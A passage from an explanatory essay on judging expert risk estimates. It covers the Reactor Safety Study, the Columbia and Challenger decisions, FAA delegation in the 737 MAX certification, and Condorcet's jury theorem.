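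Bravo shows that capable scientists who knew lives were at stake could make two large errors in the same test. It isn't an example of a tiny probability that proved wrong, because Kunkle and Ristvet record no probability for fallout reaching the atolls. It also can't show how often such errors happen, since people remember Bravo because it went wrong.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators published tiny probabilities for nuclear reactor accidents. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the risk. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

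Rasmussen's team used diagrams called fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with an accident, such as a melted reactor core, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and works forward to its consequences. The analysts then estimated how often each part fails and combined the estimates.

In an invented example, a reactor core melts only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in a million times. But if a fire also disables both pumps once in 10,000 times, the true chance is about 100 times higher. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single event a common-cause failure. An analyst who leaves it out can badly underestimate the chance of a meltdown even if every other number is right.

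The summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the yearly chance of a person living near a reactor dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion. By its figures, lightning was 2,500 times more dangerous, and other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. Notes under the charts put the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

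Operating experience could not confirm a probability this small. American commercial reactors of the same type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only rates higher than about one meltdown per 67 reactor-years. Any claim that the reactors were safer than that depended on calculations from the trees.

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the commission appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis and including past critics and defenders of the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they said they could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

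Some of the faults they found would make reactors look too safe. The study had treated common-cause failures inadequately, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as it claimed. Other faults would make reactors look too dangerous. Rasmussen's team had often used regulators' cautious assumptions, and had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the presenter asked Lewis whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were, and Lewis replied, "That's exactly right."

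When the study came out in 1975, the commission's chairman called it "soundly based and impressive." On January 18, 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. In a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), then its chairman, sent to Congress, the commission also said it no longer considered the estimate of the overall risk reliable.

The commission kept the method, as the reviewers had recommended. Its staff could use fault trees to compare one kind of accident with another, but they could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. Anyone who used the study's overall results to compare nuclear power with other risks had to mention how hard it is to be confident in risk estimates far below the levels shown by experience.

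The trees were probably better at showing which accidents to worry about than how likely they were. Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission had paid too little attention to the study's finding that small coolant leaks and human errors were important sources of risk. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, coolant escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

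None of this proves that the study's estimate was too low. Science Applications, an American consulting firm, disputed that part of the Lewis review. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the average figure was most likely 12 times too high, but also that the stated error range was too small by a factor of 13. The two groups disagreed about whether the study was too pessimistic, but both thought it understated its uncertainty.

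### Is the second term only a guess?

The formula's obvious weakness is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because few people have any idea what number to use. The choice matters a great deal. The table varies only this guess, keeping the reported probability of one in a billion and the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
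|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues reply by asking how low the guessed chance of disaster, if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be for a project to be acceptable. In their test case, the Large Hadron Collider, they treat 1,000 expected deaths as the acceptable limit and assume a one in 10,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They think nobody may assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

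This reply correctly identifies the number that someone has to defend, but 0.15 percent is less bold than they suggest. A reader who learns that a safety report is flawed can still rely on whatever she had reason to believe without it, including how earlier machines behaved. That will sometimes justify a very low probability, but rarely one in a billion.

A critic might also point out that a flawed argument isn't evidence of danger. For example, after the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom identified a gap in its safety case. People can only ever observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

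But the formula doesn't require a flaw to be a sign of danger. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that more uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it. They reply that when the reported chance is one in a billion, correcting a mistake can lower it by at most one in a billion but can raise it by far more. This reply works for very small probabilities, but not for a reported risk of one in three, where a mistake could easily go either way.

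Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not make all assurances worthless, or forbid dropping a pencil, even though any argument might be flawed. They reason that nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. This reasoning works for pencils but is less helpful once someone has proposed a way for the disaster to happen, however far-fetched, because the leader then has to decide how seriously to take that proposal.

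A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses can reduce doubt about a very small probability, because it is less likely that both are wrong. People also sensibly rely on some tiny probabilities. Lotteries depend on estimates of chances below one in a million, but they have simple rules and a long record of winners to support those estimates.

The paper acknowledges that it could be wrong, and it was wrong about lithium-7. But suppose there is a 90 percent chance that readers should accept the experts' figure of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that the risk is about one in a million. The average is then about one in 10 million, still 100 times the reported figure. So a leader can stop treating one in a billion as a fact without being convinced by the whole argument.

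### What a leader can ask

The most useful question is probably "If this analysis turned out to be wrong, why would we still be safe?", because it addresses P(X | not A) without requiring anyone to invent a number. A good answer gives a reason that doesn't depend on the analysis, such as a way to stop the process once it has started. Repeating the analysis with more confidence doesn't help.

A leader should ask which parts of the number came from counting and which from judgment. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of research on expert judgment, concludes that experts' estimates of risk plausibly deserve special weight only when they concern "well understood local causal mechanisms." An engineer's estimate of how often a valve sticks could meet that standard more easily than an estimate of how often a whole plant will fail in a way nobody has seen.

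If the experts' model also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, a leader can ask whether those have happened about as often as predicted. Ord and colleagues recommend this test, which needs only a list of incidents. She can also ask whether anyone had the job of arguing that the danger is real, as Ord suggested for the Manhattan Project, and what that person found.

The forecasters at the Bravo briefing had assumed the worst about the low winds. It would have been worth asking them which other conditions they had not treated the same way. They might not have thought of the stratosphere, but they would at least have had to list what they were taking for granted.

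Finally, she can ask whether the experts would give the same advice if the risk were 1,000 times higher. If they would, she needn't worry about the exact figure. If they wouldn't, she should find out what it would cost to protect people in case the argument is wrong, which she can ask without understanding the science. Before the 1952 test, the Americans moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. In 1954, with a smaller budget and the reassuring results of that test, the planners decided not to evacuate the atolls near Bikini.

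## How do experts' doubts get lost before they reach the decision-maker?

A leader can't ask about doubts she has never heard of. Experts' doubts can get lost at the third of the four steps from claim to decision, when someone reports the result of a check to the person who must act on it. The losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 are unusually well documented examples, because investigators could compare what the engineers told each other with what the managers heard.

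### The foam and the Crater program

NASA launched the space shuttle Columbia on January 16, 2003, with seven astronauts on board. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. In a case study of the accident, NASA (2011) describes the foam as 21 to 27 inches long and moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. Tiles protected the underside of the wing from the heat of re-entry, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, protected its front edge. A hole in either could let in gas hot enough to destroy the wing.

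Most of what is known about the next two weeks comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Analysts saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate it. For the tiles they used a program called Crater, based on a formula from 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting spacecraft. Engineers had later adapted it to shuttle tiles, and normally used it on launch day to judge whether falling ice could do harm. The formula is

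depth of hole = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (v − v₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × τ^(1/6)).

Here L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, v is its speed at right angles to the tile, and v₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and τ are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments, so there is little reason to trust the formula for debris very different from what the experimenters fired.

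The largest projectiles in those experiments had a volume of three cubic inches. The board estimated the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large, while the team estimated at the time that it was 640 times as large. The Boeing engineer who ran the Crater program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this analysis. More experienced colleagues in California had performed or supervised the Crater work on all earlier missions, but the engineer didn't consult them.

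The Crater formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath. The Debris Assessment Team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But nobody had tested whether that layer would stop debris so large. The team assumed that a formula that was pessimistic about small pieces of debris would also be pessimistic about a huge one, whereas LA-602 made pessimistic assumptions about the very reaction it studied.

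For the front edge of the wing, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It implied that debris hitting at more than 15 degrees would go through. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit the front edge at 21 degrees, but the analysts judged that it wouldn't penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody did any further analysis. The foam had in fact hit the front edge. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) reported that investigators tested such an impact that July and got a hole.

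### From forty minutes to three

At 7 a.m. on January 24, the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they didn't know where the piece of foam had hit and that the piece was hundreds of times larger than anything in Crater's test data.

Their slides were less clear. One was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" and gave the difference in size only in its last line. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting data whose critique the Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed, suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

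The engineers concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight, which is a weaker claim than saying there was no danger. That distinction was lost within the hour. At eight o'clock McCormack summarized the results for the Mission Management Team, led by Linda Ham, without showing the slides. The discussion lasted about three minutes, compared with 40 for the engineers' briefing.

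McCormack mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. But he called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and didn't tell the managers how far the foam strike was outside the range Crater had been tested on. So they heard that the program's inputs were uncertain, but not that the program itself might be useless for this purpose. Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and McCormack said, "Right." The official minutes left out the discussion. A flight director had told the astronauts by email the night before that there was "absolutely no concern for entry."

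Ham had received at least one clear warning. On January 22 she asked by email whether NASA could say that foam was too light to ever cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, who was responsible for how the parts of the shuttle worked together, answered "NO." He wrote that foam could cause a fatal accident and listed the panels on the front of the wing among the most vulnerable areas.

The engineers also weakened their own message. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the debris team, complained on January 26 that Ham had been left with the false impression that the analysis was complete on the 24th, but he accepted the final result. On January 27, a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed that there was no safety issue. They all agreed, even though most of the structural engineers still wanted pictures of the wing.

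### The refused pictures

Engineers and their managers made three separate requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which the military could have taken. The film analysts asked on January 17. On January 21 a contractor's manager asked by phone, and Rocha asked by email on behalf of the debris team: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so shuttle managers took it for something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

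On January 22 Wayne Hale, another shuttle manager, asked the military to start planning for pictures, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no, but she never asked the debris team. A contractor's manager told the team's other leader that NASA would seek pictures only if the need was "mandatory," a word most of the team couldn't define when the board later asked. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the pictures it needed to find out how bad it was.

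Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible." He showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

According to notes the board obtained, Ham said nobody could do anything about the damage even if they saw it. Managers also doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, although nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph. The board later had NASA study whether a rescue would have been possible. If managers had discovered the damage in the first week, workers might have had the shuttle Atlantis ready to launch by February 10, five days before Columbia's crew ran out of the chemical that cleaned their air. NASA considered this difficult but feasible. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing everyone on board.

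### The night before Challenger

Seventeen years earlier, before the Challenger launch, engineers had stated their doubts much more firmly. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch in the cold forecast for the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would be too stiff to work, and recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature at the coldest earlier launch.

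NASA's managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager. Thiokol then withdrew its advice, over the objections of its engineers. A joint failed the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The managers on the call had heard the warning clearly, but the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about Thiokol's original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

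The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a similar gap in estimates of how often a shuttle would be lost. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

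The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' estimate of one in 100, it would have been about 39 percent. The record makes the managers' estimate very hard to defend, though it can't show that the engineers' estimate was exactly right.

### Why the warnings failed

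The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes this to the "normalization of deviance," in which people who repeatedly break a rule without harm come to see breaking it as normal. NASA's own requirements said that the tank must not shed debris, yet debris had hit the shuttle on every flight. Large pieces of foam had come off the same part of the tank on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. When this happened in October 2002, managers chose for the first time not to classify the foam loss as an anomaly, which they would have had to resolve before the next launch. Part of the case for continuing to fly was that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Ham had attended the review that accepted this argument, but during Columbia's flight she wrote, "Rationale was lousy then and still is."

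Feynman had criticized the same reasoning about the O-rings. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, and managers took the safe return of those flights as evidence that erosion was acceptable. But the designers had never meant the rings to erode, so the erosion was a warning.

The timing supports Vaughan's explanation. Shuttle managers had decided that the strike on Columbia was not a safety issue by the afternoon of January 17, before any analysis had begun. When debris hit Atlantis in 1988, two years after the loss of Challenger, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera the day after launch. Her explanation accounts less well for the film analysts and the debris team, who were alarmed even though they knew about the same safe landings.

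Pressure to keep to a schedule may explain some of the difference. NASA had promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and had sent managers a screen saver counting down to that date. Senior officials told the board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the board believed the workforce. Most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next flight, which a serious safety problem could have delayed. The board concluded that the deadline influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia's launch, but said only that it "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam strikes in October 2002 and on Columbia. The evidence that schedule pressure affected the decision to keep flying after October 2002 is stronger than the evidence that it affected the refusal of pictures, though Ham did worry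 that turning Columbia for the camera would interrupt its experiments.

Tufte blames poor presentation. According to Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* (2012), he complained that the Challenger charts listed O-ring damage by launch date instead of temperature. The Rogers Commission later compared all the earlier flights and found damage on three of the 20 at 66 degrees or warmer, and on all four at 63 degrees or colder. Nobody made that comparison during the teleconference, and it could have changed the result. But Thiokol's engineers had already said plainly that NASA shouldn't launch. Tufte's explanation fits the Columbia pictures badly, because managers cancelled the request for them two days before the engineers presented their slides.

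The refused pictures are best explained by managers putting the burden of proof on the people who were worried. The board wrote that operations must be "proved safe, rather than the other way around," and that NASA had reversed this rule. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, testified that his side had likewise had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe. Managers could demand such proof even after hearing the warning, and years of safe flights probably made the demand seem reasonable to them.

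Ham had reason to order the pictures even if she did not believe the engineers. Under the earlier rule for weighing a benefit against a possible loss, even a small chance of saving seven people was worth more than a few hours of experiments.

All these explanations come from studying disasters. Nobody has examined the emails from safe flights as carefully, and they may contain many similar warnings that turned out to be mistaken. That makes it hard to say how often a manager should stop a flight because an engineer is worried, but it does much less to justify refusing to investigate the concern.

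### What NASA changed

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters that was supposed to monitor the shuttle independently. By 2003 the shuttle program paid for much of its own safety work, and one official both advised the program on safety and led a review of that work for headquarters. NASA's highest-ranking safety official heard about the request for pictures of Columbia and left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

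The board recommended a technical authority outside the program, with control over safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA gave senior engineers and safety officials their own line of authority to headquarters, and set up a formal process for appealing disputed decisions, up to the head of the agency if necessary. The board also wanted crews or cameras to inspect every shuttle in orbit, and NASA made this routine when flights resumed in 2005. Routine inspection was probably the most direct remedy for what had gone wrong with Columbia, because engineers no longer had to justify a request for pictures.

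The new arrangements were soon tested. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching Discovery because they worried about foam on another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's head, listened to them but launched anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew what his experts thought when he made the decision. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove he was right.

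In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Boeing considered the capsule safe, but NASA eventually brought it back empty, and the astronauts came home on another spacecraft in March 2025. The experts' doubts evidently influenced NASA's decision. But investigators found "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" as well as hardware failures, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) also describes hostile treatment of safety engineers and disregard for dissenting views.

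In February 2026 NASA (2026) put the Starliner flight in its most serious class of mishap. Jared Isaacman, the agency's new head, said it should have done so from the start. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that he blamed the failure on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and flights on schedule. By then, NASA's engineers had been able to make formal appeals for more than 15 years, but doing so still meant arguing with the people they worked with every day.

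## What happens when a regulator lets the manufacturer check its own work?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner before airlines can use it, but the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after investigating two crashes.

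Congress first allowed aircraft manufacturers to check their own work in the 1920s. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes how the FAA came to rely on individual engineers who worked on the aircraft they assessed. These engineers usually had 15 to 20 years' experience. The manufacturer paid and usually nominated them, while the FAA chose, trained and supervised them.

In 2005 the FAA set up a program, fully in place by 2009, that authorizes companies to run units of their own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people in 2019. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had asked the review team, which came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how the 737 MAX was approved.

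### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA delegates partly because it is short of staff. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designated engineers rose by 330 percent and FAA certification staff by 31 percent. But Downer argues that the FAA could not do the work itself even with unlimited money, because its staff lack the knowledge that comes from building a particular aircraft. In 1989 an internal review found that the FAA had delegated practically all the certification of the 747-400's flight management system. Its staff didn't know the system well enough to say how to test it.

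Detailed rules don't remove the need for this knowledge. To certify a jet engine, for example, testers fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots. The birds have to hit the engine's most vulnerable point, which engineers have to identify. Critics wanted a faster test, because airliners may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that 200 knots was harsher because each blade then cuts a bigger slice of bird. The pilots' association questioned whether anyone had proved this.

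### Judging people instead of airplanes

Downer concludes that the FAA mostly assesses the people who build airplanes instead of the airplanes themselves, which he calls second-order regulation. FAA staff may be unable to design a flight computer, but they know enough to talk to the engineers who can. Over the years they hear which engineers are careful and which systems worry their colleagues. A British defense regulator described finding good and bad groups inside one organization, including some "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" (a slot machine). This is the kind of indirect evidence Goldman described, but the FAA can collect it for decades, while the administrator in Miami had one meeting.

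In the 1970s, economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago argued that powerful industries come to dominate the agencies that regulate them, which they called regulatory capture. If Downer is right, the FAA's dependence on Boeing for its knowledge of Boeing's airplanes is poor evidence of capture by itself, because even an honest and well-funded regulator would depend on the manufacturer. Stronger evidence is a regulator siding with the company against the regulator's own specialists. The House committee's staff found that FAA managers had done this over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

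Official reviews have mostly dismissed worries about a conflict of interest, arguing that crashes hurt a manufacturer's sales. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines canceled their options to buy McDonnell Douglas's DC-10, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete, since aircraft would not need FAA certification if self-interest were enough to make them safe. A manufacturer's survival also depends on getting new designs to market, and an engineer who helped build a system is not its most impartial judge.

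### The software on the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model and gave it larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

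Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Test flights then showed that the airplane also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment were never updated to describe the extension to low speeds.

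The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing expected pilots to notice and correct this within four seconds. In that time the stabilizer would move

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. A full movement of 2.5 degrees takes just over nine seconds, so a slower pilot would face more than twice as much.

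The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. It allows one second to recognize the fault and three to react. The review team found no study supporting the figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected a problem. Nobody designed a test of how ordinary crews would cope with MCAS. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic." Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and no rule required it to.

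Boeing's safety assessment also used a questionable probability. A "hazardous" MCAS failure had to have a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by one in 1,000, its figure for how often the airplane would be in conditions where the failure was hazardous, so a failure with a chance of one in 10,000 could pass. The review team objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and wasn't meant for this purpose.

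The MAX counted as a new version of an airplane the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the rules required Boeing to reassess only its changes and whatever they affected. Boeing had not changed the sensors, and nobody thought MCAS affected them. But with MCAS, a faulty sensor could endanger the airplane in a new way.

### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches.

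The next day another crew took off in the same airplane. According to the Indonesian accident report, which the House Transportation Committee draws on, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after takeoff. The Ethiopian investigators' interim report says that MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

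Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, but MCAS caused an emergency that few pilots knew could happen. Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, which also left the FAA board that decides on training without a full understanding of the system. Some critics blamed the airlines, and Lion Air did have a poor safety record. Indonesian investigators also rejected photographs that its mechanic had offered as evidence of the sensor repair.

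### What the FAA knew

The review team wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS," but the information was scattered across many documents and reached groups that didn't talk to each other. The FAA at first kept the job of checking the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

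Some of Boeing's designated engineers knew more. In 2016 one of them raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later brought down both airplanes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and nobody told the FAA. In 2013, during an internal discussion of how to describe MCAS, a designated engineer had agreed to present it as part of an older function, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing's interest in preventing a crash did not give it a reason to tell the regulator everything.

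These episodes are a serious problem for second-order regulation, which depends on engineers talking freely to the regulator. Members of Boeing's unit had to try to resolve difficulties inside the unit before involving the FAA. Company-run units may therefore have weakened the informal contact that Downer thought made delegation work.

The FAA also had reasons to doubt the people it relied on. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases, and had to promise that the two most senior people in its unit would not advocate for the company. In November 2016, 39 percent of Boeing's designated engineers said in an internal survey that they had experienced "undue pressure." The FAA may not have seen that survey, but it had interviewed unit members itself and made a finding about undue pressure. An agency that judges people instead of technology should have treated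 such evidence as a reason to delegate less.

The House report and the international review agree that the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough to judge it. The House report uses harsher language, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reached the same conclusion about the FAA. Its audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS only after the first crash.

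It is less clear whether the FAA would have caught the problem if it had kept the work. The review team believed the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design. FAA engineers would have had no product to defend, and they might have asked why a system that could push the nose down relied on one sensor. But the FAA had only two technical staff for each Boeing program, some with little experience. The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer might well have accepted it too, in which case moving the check to the FAA would not have fixed the error. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process.

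### The case for delegation

In August 2018, two months before the first crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. The FAA delegated heavily throughout this period, so delegation is at least compatible with a very good safety record.

That record can't show that delegation made flying safer, or even that it did no harm. The FAA delegated work both before and during the improvement, and there is no similar American industry without delegation for comparison. Aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control were also changing. The figures for American airlines leave out both MAX crashes, because those happened to foreign airlines flying an American design.

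The average crash rate can also be low even when one airplane model is dangerous. Worldwide, about one in every 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights ended in a fatal crash, so two crashes would normally take five or six million flights. Fewer than 400 MAX jets were in service when the FAA grounded them. Even if all had flown six times a day since the first delivery 22 months earlier, they would have made only about 1.6 million flights.

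In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2016) attributes the reliability of jetliners partly to designs that change slowly. MCAS broke with that pattern by using the stabilizer in a way no earlier 737 had, so the long safety record was weak evidence that MCAS was safe.

The best argument for delegation is that the FAA would struggle to do the work itself. To replace Boeing's unit, the FAA would have to make its Boeing office more than 30 times larger. It would probably have to hire many of the new staff from Boeing, and their knowledge would go out of date once they stopped working on new designs. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the use of designated engineers "not only appropriate but indispensable."

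The FAA could have left hundreds of routine checks to Boeing and still examined MCAS itself. The review team accepted extensive delegation if the FAA supervised it properly. The team also recommended that the agency hire more experienced engineers and be directly involved in safety-critical work.

### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features, and the FAA has a say in who joins a company's unit. The FAA may not delegate checks on a critical feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond to it. This last rule addresses the four-second problem if the FAA looks beyond its own guidance.

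Two months later, the inspector general said it was still unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the audit's conclusion that "much work remains." The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The airplane had left Boeing's factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place, so the fault this time was in assembly rather than design. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026.

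By then the FAA was also returning some of Boeing's authority. The FAA requires an airworthiness certificate for each finished airplane, in addition to approving the design. It had taken over issuing these certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing them in alternating weeks. Funk (2026) writes in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the two were reporting similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA allowed Boeing to issue all the certificates again, and its administrator said that inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

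Taking turns was a sensible way to test a delegate, because the FAA did a large share of the work itself and could compare the results. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and may have been more careful than usual. The test also covered only the final check of finished airplanes, not the approval of designs. A 737 MAX with the original MCAS could have passed that check, because it would have matched the design the FAA had approved.

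## Does asking more experts make the answer more reliable?

A leader who doesn't want to depend on one expert can ask several. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much this can help. Suppose three experts judge whether a design is safe, each of them is right 90 percent of the time, and the leader goes with the majority. The majority is right if all three experts are right, or if two are right and any one of the three is wrong:

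0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

If three experts each have a 90 percent chance of judging a claim correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. With five such experts the figure is 99.1 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

Condorcet's theorem assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It also assumes that every expert has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above 50 percent. If each expert is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time, and adding more experts lowers that figure further. The experts' errors must also be independent, meaning that one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

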